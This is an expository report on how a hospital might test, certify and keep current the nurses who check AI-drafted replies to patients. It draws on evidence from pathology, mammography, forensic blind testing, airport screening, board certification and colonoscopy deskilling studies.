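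This test has the same length and pass mark as the hospital's ten-draft test. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time would pass by luck 38% of the time. Pathologists' organisations objected to the test partly because it was so short. In 2009, the government proposed using 20 slides every two years, but did not adopt this at the time. With 20 slides and the same pass mark, the same reviewer would pass about 21% of the time, which is better but still not very good.

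A reasonable defence of the short test is that it needs to catch only people who are far below the standard. Someone who is right 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a ten-slide test, and has to take it again every year. This supports using a short test to flag very weak readers, but not treating a pass as proof that a reader is good.

A person who calls a high-grade or cancerous slide normal fails the ten-slide test, whatever their other answers. A careful reader who misses one such slide in 20 would have about a 10% chance of failing on those slides alone if the test contained two of them. A hospital that automatically failed anyone who missed a life-threatening error would also fail some careful checkers.

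### Breast screening and the comparison with real results

Britain's PERFORMS scheme and Australia's BREAST programme test people who read mammograms on sets of past cases with known outcomes. Cancer is far more common in these sets than in real screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has it. Readers learn which cancers they missed and how they compare with their colleagues, so the schemes serve mainly as training and self-assessment.

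Breast screening is also one of the few fields where researchers can compare test scores with results at work, because a cancer that one reader misses may be found by a second reader or show up later. Studies have found weak to moderate links between the two. Weak links are partly to be expected, because the records from real screening are imprecise. A reader who examines 5,000 women a year might see 40 cancers. If she catches 85% of cancers in the long run, luck alone will typically move her yearly result by five or six percentage points.

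Noise in either the test scores or the work record lowers the correlation between them. If the test has a reliability of 0.7 and the work record has a reliability of 0.5, the highest correlation to expect is √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.59, even if both measure the same ability. The hospital should do this calculation before it compares its test with results on the ward. Otherwise, it might abandon a good test because the work record is unreliable.

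People sometimes do worse on a test than at work. David Gur and colleagues reported in 2008 that radiologists performed better in the clinic than when they read the same mammograms again in a laboratory. Readers in a laboratory know that no patient depends on their answers. The hospital therefore can't assume that its test will always overstate how well reviewers do at work.

### Forensic examiners and tests they don't know about

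Forensic examiners decide whether two fingerprints came from the same finger or whether a particular gun fired a bullet. Their laboratories have long used announced proficiency tests. In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology criticised these tests as unrepresentative of real cases, and quoted the head of a leading test provider as saying that the forensic community favoured easy tests. The provider sells its tests to the laboratories, which would rather not see their examiners fail. Companies that sell reviewing certificates to hospitals would have a similar incentive to make their tests easy.

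The Houston Forensic Science Center began using blind tests in 2015. Its quality staff make up cases and send them through the usual channels so that examiners won't know they are tests. Examiners have recognised only a small share of them. This is encouraging for employers who want to hide test cases in ordinary work, though making the evidence, packaging and paperwork convincing took a lot of effort.

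In the centre's early firearms results, examiners made no outright errors, but they called a large share of the comparisons inconclusive. Whether that counts as good performance depends on how inconclusive answers are scored, since an examiner who gave no other answer would avoid all errors without ever helping an investigation. A nurse who refers every difficult draft to a physician would look equally safe. The hospital should record referrals separately and count how many were for sound drafts.

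### Why rare flaws are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment that confirmed the effect in professional screeners, so expertise doesn't remove it.

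Part of the explanation is that people become less willing to flag problems. If nearly every draft is fine, a nurse with a slight doubt has good reason to expect that this one is fine too, so she raises fewer false alarms and misses more flaws. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians found about a third of the errors when four drafts in 18 were flawed. If the same effect holds for text, they would find a smaller share on a ward where one draft in 50 is flawed.

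The effect can also make d′ misleading when the curves for sound and flawed cases differ in width. For baggage images, research cited by Buser suggests a slope of about 0.6. Suppose the slope is also 0.6 for reviewer B from the scoring example, who catches 70% of flawed drafts and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones in the test. On the ward, he becomes more reluctant to flag, and his false-alarm rate falls to 2%. His hit rate falls to 52%, but his d′ rises from 1.81 to 2.11. The hospital would think he had improved when he was missing more flawed drafts. It should therefore compare hit rates and false-alarm rates as well as d′, or use d<sub>a</sub>.

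Airports plant images of threats partly to counteract the effect, by giving screeners something to find. The logic is sensible, but the study by Buser and colleagues had no comparison group without planted images, so it can't show how much the images help.

### Planting errors in live AI-drafted work

A hospital could use the same approach by mixing test drafts into a nurse's normal queue. It could alter the draft for a real patient, as cabin baggage systems alter the image of a real bag, or it could invent the patient, the message and the draft. Invented cases are safer because no real patient waits for the reply. They are also more useful because every nurse can receive the same case and the hospital can include sound drafts to measure false alarms. But nurses who know their patients may notice an unfamiliar name, so invented cases will work best where a central team answers messages for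 many clinics.

The most important safeguard is to make sure a planted draft can't reach anyone. The hospital should give the invented patient an account with no recipient, rather than rely on software to catch the draft at the last moment. The account also has to be cut off from prescriptions, appointments and billing, because a conscientious nurse might order a blood test or call the pharmacy as well as edit the reply. The case should end with a message on her screen as soon as she approves, corrects or refers the draft, or starts any other action on it.

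If the hospital does alter real drafts, it should require a second look, as the airport does. Once the nurse has responded to the planted version, the original draft should replace it for a normal review. The hospital should leave out messages that might be urgent, since even a short delay could do harm. It should also check that no planted sentence remains in the final reply or the patient's record.

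Staff should know about the programme, but not which drafts are planted. The screeners in the study knew the airport was monitoring them with planted images, and their scores were still informative. The hospital can explain roughly how many drafts are planted, who sees the results and what happens to someone who scores badly. Keeping the programme secret would make the test look like a trap and would gain little, because the first nurse to receive a feedback message would tell her colleagues.

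Feedback should come immediately and show the flaw in the draft. After a miss, for example, the message could highlight the ibuprofen and the warfarin entry in the record. When a nurse flags a real draft, a message that "no error was planted here" could easily sound like "this draft is fine", which is the mistake that worries airport researchers. It would be safer to tell her that the draft is real and that her concern has gone to a physician.

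Suppose a nurse reviews 40 real drafts a day for 250 days a year, and the hospital adds 4% more, half of which are flawed. The figures below use the earlier assumptions about base rate, reading time and the cost of preparing drafts.

| | Over one year |
|---|---|
| Real drafts | 10,000, of which 200 are flawed |
| Planted drafts | 200 flawed and 200 sound |
| Share of all drafts that are flawed | 3.8%, up from 2% |
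| Extra reading per nurse, at two minutes a draft | About 13 hours |
| Preparing 400 planted drafts | 450 hours, or $45,000 |

With 200 cases of each kind, the standard error of d′ is about 0.15 for reviewers like A and B, which is smaller than the hospital's full certification test would give for either. The cases also come from ordinary shifts, with the usual interruptions. But collecting them takes a year, and a nurse's ability may change in that time. After three months she will have seen only about 50 flawed drafts, which is enough for useful feedback but too few to justify taking her off the work unless she is missing nearly all of them.

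The hospital can use the same 400 drafts for all its nurses, as long as the nurses don't discuss them. It should keep these drafts out of the certification test, so that nobody sees an exam case at work first. It will also need new drafts every year, and should start by replacing the ones whose errors almost everyone catches.

A hospital could occasionally run a covert test of the rest of the process, because a well-trained nurse can't correct a dangerous draft if the message sits in the wrong inbox for three days. A volunteer with an invented medical record could send a message through the portal, and the hospital could follow it from the first reader to the final reply.

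## How a test credential compares with competence shown in practice

A nurse who approves replies to patients does more than look for flaws. She may know that one patient always plays down his pain, or that another can't afford the medicine in the draft. If she thinks a reply is dangerous and the physician disagrees, she has to persuade him or go to someone else. A test of 150 drafts samples very little of this, which is a good reason to look at how reviewers do the job.

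Experienced people also notice things that a test designer might not think to include. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that babies were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular cases and listed the warning signs they had used, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An exam based on the textbooks of the time would have given these nurses no credit for their skill, and might even have marked some of their correct judgements wrong.

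### When experience deserves trust

Kahneman, who had long studied errors of judgement, and Klein, who had studied how experts such as fire commanders make good decisions, worked together to establish when professional intuition deserves trust. They concluded that it needs a regular environment, with reliable signs of what is happening, and a real chance to learn those signs through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Long-term political forecasters lack these conditions, and Kahneman and Klein cite research in which highly experienced forecasters did no better than untrained newspaper readers. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specific conditions.

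Checking AI-drafted replies seems regular enough. Kahneman and Klein count medicine as a fairly regular environment, and taking ibuprofen with warfarin is as risky this year as it was last year. The drafting tool's behavior is less stable, because the supplier may replace the underlying model. A nurse who has learned that the tool gets children's doses right may keep trusting it after an update has made it worse.

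Feedback is the bigger problem. A fire commander and colleagues can see a fire spread, and the colleagues may say that somebody else would have stopped it sooner, but when a nurse approves a flawed reply, there is usually no visible sign of the mistake. Suppose she reviews 10,000 drafts a year, 200 of them flawed, and catches 70% of the flawed ones, missing 60. Many of these will do no harm, because the patient ignores the advice or is lucky. If someone traces one in 20 back to her, she will hear about three mistakes a year and could easily conclude that she misses almost nothing. She learns just as little from false alarms, since nobody tells her when a draft she rewrote was already fine.

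People can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease he had predicted. Reviewers can be misled in a milder way, because each approval that leads to no complaint seems to confirm that the draft was sound.

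Twenty years of treating patients is also different from 20 years of reviewing. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are expert at some of their tasks and not at others. They give the example of auditors who are good with figures such as unpaid invoices but less good at spotting signs of fraud. A physician may have learned a lot from seeing whether her treatments worked, but very little about reviewing other people's drafts. A hospital can give reviewers feedback by planting errors in their ordinary work, as airports do, so a year of reviewing there should teach more than a year without that feedback.

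### Whether seniority predicts performance

Reviews of research on doctors give no clear support for using years of service as a qualification. *The relationship between clinical experience and quality of health care* (2005) covered 62 evaluations of doctors' knowledge or quality of care. In 32, performance fell with years in practice on every outcome, and in another 13 it fell on some outcomes. Only two showed any straightforward improvement with experience. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covered later studies, and its results were more favorable to more experienced doctors. Of its 63 evaluations, 27 showed at least a partly positive link with experience, 22 showed none and 14 showed at least a partly negative one.

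The positive results in the 2021 review were clearest for safety, particularly in surgery. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, found a similar pattern in 17 studies. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, though the results for deaths linked to the operation were inconsistent. The three studies of non-surgical care provided some evidence that patients of younger physicians had lower mortality. This difference fits Kahneman and Klein's argument, because a surgeon often learns within hours or days that something has gone wrong. But all 17 studies were observational, and Heybati and colleagues rated seven as having a severe or critical risk of bias.

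Seniority is also hard to separate from other influences on a doctor's results. A doctor with 30 years in practice trained 30 years ago, so her results may reflect what medical schools taught then. Senior doctors may also get sicker patients. Lee, Han and Moon report in *Impact of Hospitalists Years of Experience on Clinical Outcomes of Inpatients* that patients of more experienced hospital physicians did better after discharge, but that deaths in hospital were higher among patients of physicians with four years' experience. The more experienced physicians tended to have more urgent cases, which may explain the higher deaths.

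One study looks at a task closer to reviewing, although it uses research abstracts rather than AI drafts. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* reports that older physicians were worse at judging abstracts that claimed too much. Physicians who had led research were better at this, but they were also too critical of properly written abstracts. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from being readier to object, rather than from being better at telling overstated abstracts from proper ones.

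There is very little direct evidence on AI errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency physicians in Seoul edit AI-drafted discharge notes for 50 cases. The drafts contained one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. This is only weak evidence that seniority helps, because if exactly one of the six had missed the error at random, there would still be a one-in-six chance that it was the least experienced.

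Self-rated advanced programmers did better than beginners in the programming experiment, while senior radiologists in Wenzhou did no better than junior ones in the radiology experiment. Only seven advanced programmers and two radiologists at each level took part, so a hospital can't use either result to decide how many years of service to require.

### Whether board certification predicts patients' outcomes

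In the United States, doctors can obtain certification from a specialty board in addition to their licence. The most useful study for this comparison, *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024), followed 6,898 newly trained hospital physicians through 455,120 hospital stays. The researchers had each physician's score on the internal medicine board's exam and the "milestone" ratings that supervisors gave at the end of training.

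Patients whose physician scored in the top quarter on the exam were 8.0% less likely to die and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days than patients whose physician scored in the bottom quarter. Average seven-day mortality was 3.5%, so the difference in mortality amounts to roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. High milestone ratings were not associated with better results on any outcome. Patients of highly rated physicians had slightly higher seven-day mortality than patients of poorly rated ones, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

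This supports tests, because the supervisors' ratings, unlike the exam scores, came from watching these physicians at work. The analysis also compared physicians within the same hospital, which removes one source of bias. However, the lead researcher works for the exam board, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the researchers thought the ratings could still help training programmes track a trainee's progress.

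*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for the American licensing exam. Among 150,907 patients of 1,744 physicians in Pennsylvania, a physician score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital. Several of the researchers worked for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-owns the exam. Differences between physicians accounted for only about 5% of the variation in mortality, and differences between hospitals for another 12%, which supports Norcini's warning that patients' outcomes are hard to attribute to one person.

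Both studies concern scores, and the evidence on holding the certificate is weaker. In Abulela and colleagues' analysis, certified physicians' patients had about 13% lower odds of death after adjustment, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out there being no difference. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes older heart attack studies with conflicting results. In one, with 101,251 patients, certified doctors were more likely to give the recommended drugs, but their patients were no less likely to die. Another found lower mortality among certified doctors' patients.

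Results from Japanese surgery are more favourable. *Outcome research on esophagectomy analyzed using nationwide databases in Japan* reports that 1.7% of patients died after oesophageal surgery by certified surgeons, compared with 2.2% after surgery by others. *Trends in the Outcomes of Advanced Hepatobiliary‐Pancreatic Surgery* also reports lower mortality for certified surgeons in liver and pancreas surgery. But general progress over six years made more difference than the certificate. Between 2014 and 2020, the adjusted odds of death for uncertified surgeons' patients fell by a third, to below the 2014 odds for certified surgeons' patients.

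Doctors choose whether to certify, so comparisons between certified and uncertified doctors are subject to self-selection. One study found that doctors who kept up their certification gave better care, but 2 Minute Medicine's summary notes that it did not examine how a doctor's workplace might affect both certification and care. A well-run hospital may encourage its doctors to certify and also give them better equipment and colleagues.

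Suppose conscientious nurses catch 70% of flawed drafts and the rest catch 50%. If only the conscientious ones apply for a reviewing certificate, and everyone who applies gets it, certified nurses will catch 70% of flawed drafts and uncertified nurses 50%. An employer could still use the certificate to choose between applicants, but the difference would disappear once the hospital required every nurse to have it. A certificate that depends on a hard test would still separate nurses even if they all had to take it.

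The broadest evidence agrees with the two American studies. ABIM's *In this edition of News and Notes…* describes a review of studies of more than a million physicians, in which better results on licensing and certification exams were associated with lower mortality, fewer complaints and lower malpractice payments. ABIM sells such exams and has an interest in this conclusion. All of these exams test medical knowledge, so the findings support the idea that a good exam can predict performance at work, but they don't validate any particular test of reviewing.

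### Supervised work with growing independence

Medical educators have a more careful way of using practice than counting years. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch educator, proposed in 2005 that they divide a profession into *entrustable professional activities*, which are tasks that a supervisor can hand over to a trainee once she is ready. The hospital would first define the task narrowly, for example "review AI-drafted replies about medicines for adults". A nurse would then move through five stages:

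1. She watches an experienced reviewer and discusses the decisions.
2. She reviews drafts herself, and a physician checks every one before it goes out.
3. She sends replies herself, with a physician on call who checks a sample afterwards.
4. She works without supervision.
5. She supervises others.

More than one supervisor should decide when she moves up, and each should record what they saw and which kinds of messages she has handled. The method suits the hospital because it ends in a decision about a specific task. It also limits the harm she can do while she learns and lets supervisors see how she deals with patients and colleagues.

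Its weakness is that supervisors can miss flaws too. Suppose the nurse reviews 300 drafts at the second stage and catches three of the six that are flawed. If the physician catches one in three of the remaining errors, the physicians' average in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, he will notice one and believe that she caught three of four flaws instead of three of six. The milestone ratings in the study by Gray and colleagues are another reason for caution, although they measured general abilities and were not used to decide whether to hand over a particular task. The hospital can correct for the supervisor's misses by adding drafts with seeded errors at the second stage.

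### Audits of past decisions

An audit covers decisions the nurse made when nobody was checking. The hospital draws a random sample from the log, including drafts she approved unchanged. It restores each original draft and the patient's record as it stood that day, and removes her name, her decision and what happened to the patient afterwards. Two clinicians judge each draft as they would a test case before the hospital compares their verdicts with hers.

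This is much less informative than it sounds when flaws are rare. Reviewer B from the scoring example catches 70% of flawed drafts and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If one draft in 50 is flawed, about 0.7% of the drafts he approves will be flawed. An audit of 100 approvals would find no misses about half the time for B, and 13% of the time for somebody who approves everything without reading it. It would find exactly one miss about 35% of the time for B and 27% of the time for the person who doesn't read, so a single miss hardly distinguishes them.

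Auditors would have to go through about 2,500 drafts to see how a reviewer handled 50 flawed ones, the number in the first part of the hospital's test. If two clinicians each spent ten minutes on every draft, that would take more than 830 hours in total. The hospital can find more flaws for the same money by sampling heavily from risky messages, such as those from patients who take warfarin, but it would then have to reweight the results to estimate the reviewer's overall rate.

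Auditors may also disagree. Song and colleagues asked three emergency physicians to rate discharge notes. The physicians' agreement was 0.39 for correctness and 0.62 for conciseness, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the notes were good, which tends to lower such figures because there is less real variation to agree about. Even so, a hospital shouldn't discipline a nurse just because one auditor disliked a draft she approved.

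### The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau ratio

Supervisors and auditors both need to know which drafts are flawed. In 2003, the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure of expertise that doesn't require this knowledge, building on an idea from the statistician William Cochran. They reasoned that experts should give different ratings to different cases and similar ratings to the same case when they see it again. The *Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau ratio* divides discrimination, which is how much a person's ratings differ between cases, by inconsistency, which is how much they vary when the same case is repeated.

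Research on clinicians gives some reason to care about consistency. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. The researcher built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test results, then used it on new patients. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model used only the clinician's own weighting, so its advantage must come from applying that weighting the same way every time.

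For the ratio, the hospital has each reviewer rate several drafts for danger from 0 to 10, then rate them again some weeks later. With *n* drafts rated *r* times each:

Discrimination = r × Σ(draft's mean − overall mean)² / (n − 1)

Inconsistency = Σ(rating − draft's mean)² / [n(r − 1)]

The table shows invented ratings from three reviewers, C, D and E.

| Draft | Status | C's ratings | D's ratings | E's ratings |
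|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin | Flawed | 9, 8 | 7, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Double dose for a child | Flawed | 7, 8 | 4, 8 | 3, 2 |
| Advice on a cold | Sound | 2, 1 | 5, 2 | 8, 9 |
| Clinic opening hours | Sound | 1, 2 | 1, 4 | 9, 8 |
| Discrimination | | 28.5 | 4.8 | 28.5 |
| Inconsistency | | 0.5 | 6.25 | 0.5 |
| Ratio | | 57 | 0.8 | 57 |

C's means for the four drafts are 8.5, 7.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and her overall mean is 4.75. The squared distances of the four means from the overall mean add up to 42.75, so her discrimination is 2 × 42.75 / 3, or 28.5. Her two ratings of each draft differ by one point, so each rating is half a point from that draft's mean. The squares of these eight distances add up to 2, and dividing by 4 gives an inconsistency of 0.5.

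D's ratio of 0.8 is about what random ratings would produce. If it stayed near that level over more drafts, the hospital could conclude that D isn't ready, without knowing which drafts were flawed. E very consistently trusts drafts that sound clinical and distrusts short, friendly ones, so her ratio is as high as C's, even though she would approve both dangerous replies. A high ratio therefore doesn't prove skill, because a reviewer can be consistently wrong.

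The ratio is most useful when no available expert can judge the work and the hospital has no answer key. The hospital can use it to rule out reviewers who contradict themselves when they see the same draft again. Reviewers may remember the first round, though, so the hospital should mix the repeated drafts with new ones and wait long enough between rounds for reviewers to forget.

### Test and practice side by side

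The costs below use the earlier assumptions of $100 an hour for clinicians' time and two minutes to review a draft.

| | Detection test | Supervised work | Audit of past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for each reviewer | About $3,560, or $1,200 if ten hospitals share the preparation | About $1,000 for a physician to check 300 drafts | About $3,300 for 100 approvals |
| Realism | Realistic drafts, but far more flaws than usual, and candidates know it is a test | Real patients and colleagues, but someone is watching | Ordinary work |
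| Comparability between employers | High, if versions of the test are equally hard | Low, because supervisors and drafts differ | Low, unless employers share rules and auditors |
| Resistance to gaming | Good if false alarms count, poor if cases leak | Poor, since a nurse can take extra care or pick easy drafts | Good if the sample is random, though referring every hard draft still looks safe |
| Speed of feedback | Days after the test | Usually the same day | Weeks or months |

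A candidate supervised on 300 ordinary drafts sees only about six flawed ones. A test costs more because somebody has to prepare and adjudicate its cases, but it shows the hospital how each candidate deals with at least 50 flaws. Test results are also easier to compare between hospitals. Although this matters little to a hospital that hires and promotes only its own staff, it matters a great deal to a nurse who changes jobs, because her new employer has no way of knowing how strict her last supervisor was.

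The methods also fail in different ways, which is a good reason to combine them. A nurse may do well on the test but skim drafts on a busy ward, which only evidence from practice will show. If an audit turns up several misses despite her good test score, the problem is probably how she works rather than what she is able to do. Another nurse may have a spotless record because nobody ever found her misses, and revealing them takes cases with known answers. Airports have already compared the two kinds of evidence, and screeners who found more planted threats were somewhat better at finding real objects in covert tests.

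The test should come first, because it shows how a nurse handles many flawed drafts before any patient depends on her. Supervisors can then decide how quickly she gains independence, and audits can show whether she keeps up the standard. Some professions also require recent practice for the same purpose. A long work record shouldn't make up for a failed test unless it includes enough drafts with known answers.

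### People whom a credential would shut out

A compulsory certificate would exclude some people who could do the job well. A part-time nurse may not be able to spare four days for the hospital's test, and a careful nurse may freeze in exams. If every employer required the certificate, they would have no other way to qualify.

American doctors also complain about having to keep renewing their board certification. Hudes (2026), in *MOC patient outcomes*, calls this one of the most time-consuming and expensive policies for physicians, and argues that it has never had to meet the standard of evidence required of drugs and devices. NBPAS's *The Monthly Dose* (2025) likewise accuses the dominant boards of burdening physicians without demonstrable benefit to patients, though NBPAS offers a rival certificate and so gains if doctors agree. The exam studies above are evidence that certification scores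 are informative, but they don't settle whether the information is worth the time and money doctors spend on certification.

Relying on competence shown in practice also shuts people out. Requiring reviewers to have ten years' experience would exclude a sharp new nurse, and the Wenzhou results suggest it might not benefit the hospital. Supervisors may also be quicker to trust people who resemble them. A test can open the job to people who would otherwise have no chance at it, such as a nurse in a hospital that lets only physicians approve replies.

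The hospital can reduce the unfairness by paying for the test and holding it during working hours. It could also let a nurse qualify through her ordinary work, by judging drafts with known answers under supervision. She would have to judge as many drafts as the test contains and meet the same standard. At the rate assumed earlier for planted drafts, she would need about six months to see 50 flawed and 100 sound ones, so the hospital would probably want to plant them more often while she is qualifying.

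## Keeping the skill and the test current after certification

A reviewer's certificate can go out of date in two ways. The nurse may lose some of her skill, for instance because an AI checker now finds most errors before she looks, and practice can help with that. Or the drafting tool may change while her skill stays the same, and the test then needs new drafts because the errors in the old ones no longer resemble those in her queue.

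### A fall in detection after doctors began using AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after this change. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

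An observational study like this can show that unaided detection fell after the clinics introduced AI, but not that AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the extra workload could explain the result. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't account for.

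On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That is also below the earlier 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI was partly making up for weaker unaided performance, but busier doctors or healthier patients could have produced the same pattern.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to find an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a letter that doctors get less practice at tasks the tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this harmful only if institutions don't preserve the skills that people need when the tool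 fails or misleads them. In a reply, three of the study's researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating.

### Studies that found no lasting loss

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and measured them after the AI was removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

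| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. This is evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true final rate from about 23% to 31%. These doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

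Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary. If so, a hospital should worry most about a nurse who normally has an AI checker and suddenly has to work without it.

Another group reports in *Reply to Henry and East* that doctors with high detection rates maintained those rates in examinations without AI, though it too advises caution. Pedersen and colleagues point out that this study lasted three years, during which the doctors might have improved anyway. A recent review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair. None of this evidence concerns people who check written work, so the hospital should measure whether its reviewers'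 skills decline rather than assume that they do.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

An organisation might also let its reviewers' skill fade because keeping it up no longer seems worth the money. Gan and Gan model this decision mathematically. They assume that evidence from people and evidence from an automated checker add up, and they measure both in units of d′ squared:

d′² = 0.25 + trained skill + checker's contribution

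The 0.25 represents people's ability to detect errors without special training. Reviewers may wrongly flag up to 5% of sound cases. This limit and d′, which measures how well reviewers distinguish flawed cases from sound ones, together determine the share of errors they catch. Trained skill fades by 15% each period unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The organisation chooses the spending that minimises the combined cost of this upkeep and missed errors.

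Trained skill adds less when the checker is good. If the checker contributes 2.25, one unit of skill raises the hit rate from 47% to 59%. If the checker contributes 16, the same unit raises the rate only from 99.1% to 99.4%. The organisation with the better checker therefore has less reason to pay for skill, and in the model it stops routine practice altogether. Gan and Gan simulated the hit rates in the table from assumed values and did not measure them in any real organisation.

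| Checker's contribution | Trained skill kept | While the checker works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, d′² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so d′ is about 4.09. When the checker fails, d′² drops to 0.73 and d′ to 0.85. The organisation then starts rebuilding skill at once, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

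The organisation's choice is reasonable, because over a long history of working and failed periods it misses an average of 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41% on average and the other misses 23%. The same choice may be harder to justify for a hospital, because its patients bear much of the harm from a bad reply. In the model, if an organisation with the middle checker bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps so little skill that it detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

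The argument depends on the assumption that a checker substitutes for skill. If a nurse needs pharmacology to judge whether the checker's warnings make sense, a better checker could make her knowledge more valuable. The model also leaves out automation bias.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining takes time, so reviewers need some skill to spare when a checker fails. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a separate example, in which the required skill is 1, people lose 10% of their skill per period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Reviewers who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods, so they are below the requirement until the training helps. To have 1 left after three periods of loss, they must start with:

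1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

On the first day, they need about 37% more skill than the job requires. The loss rate and the delay are invented, so the hospital would have to measure its own.

The d′ of 2.93 that the hospital worked out earlier gives a d′² of about 8.56, of which 8.31 is trained skill. Multiplying 8.31 by 1.372 and adding back the remaining 0.25 gives 11.65, or a d′ of about 3.41. Reviewers would have to catch 96% of flaws at the start, rather than 90%, to still be good enough three periods later.

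The reserve can be smaller if trainees are about to qualify or if another hospital can lend reviewers. The hospital could also stop using AI drafts until the checker works again, or ask reviewers to flag more readily. In the model, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the weakest figure in the table from 21.5% to 50.6%. But these measures help only after somebody notices the failure, so Gan and Gan recommend regularly testing the checker itself on new cases from current work.

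### Rules that require recent practice

Some professions require people to keep proving their skill after they qualify. Under *Title 10* of the US Code of Federal Regulations, an operator at a nuclear power plant must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. One who falls short must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction before resuming the job. Operators also take an operating test every year and, as part of a retraining programme, a written exam at least every two years. They practise some emergencies every year, such as a loss of coolant, and may use a simulator. The hospital's seeded errors similarly let reviewers practise on dangerous flaws that seldom come up.

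US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, according to Gan and Gan. They also describe a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. The study supports requiring recent practice, though it doesn't show that three landings are enough.

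Aviation also shows the problem with encouraging practice without recording it. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, because it had seen more errors in manual flying. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so. A hospital that told nurses to keep practicing a skill but didn't log the practice would have the same problem.

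### A renewal scheme for the hospital

Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to people who check automated work. The hospital's version could look like this, with assumed numbers as a starting point.

| | Reactor operators | The hospital's reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | Seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | 150 drafts a quarter without the AI checker |
| Periodic test | Annual operating test, plus a written exam | Annual unaided test with 50 flawed and 100 sound drafts |
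| Return after a gap | 40 hours under another operator's direction | 150 drafts that a physician checks before they go out |

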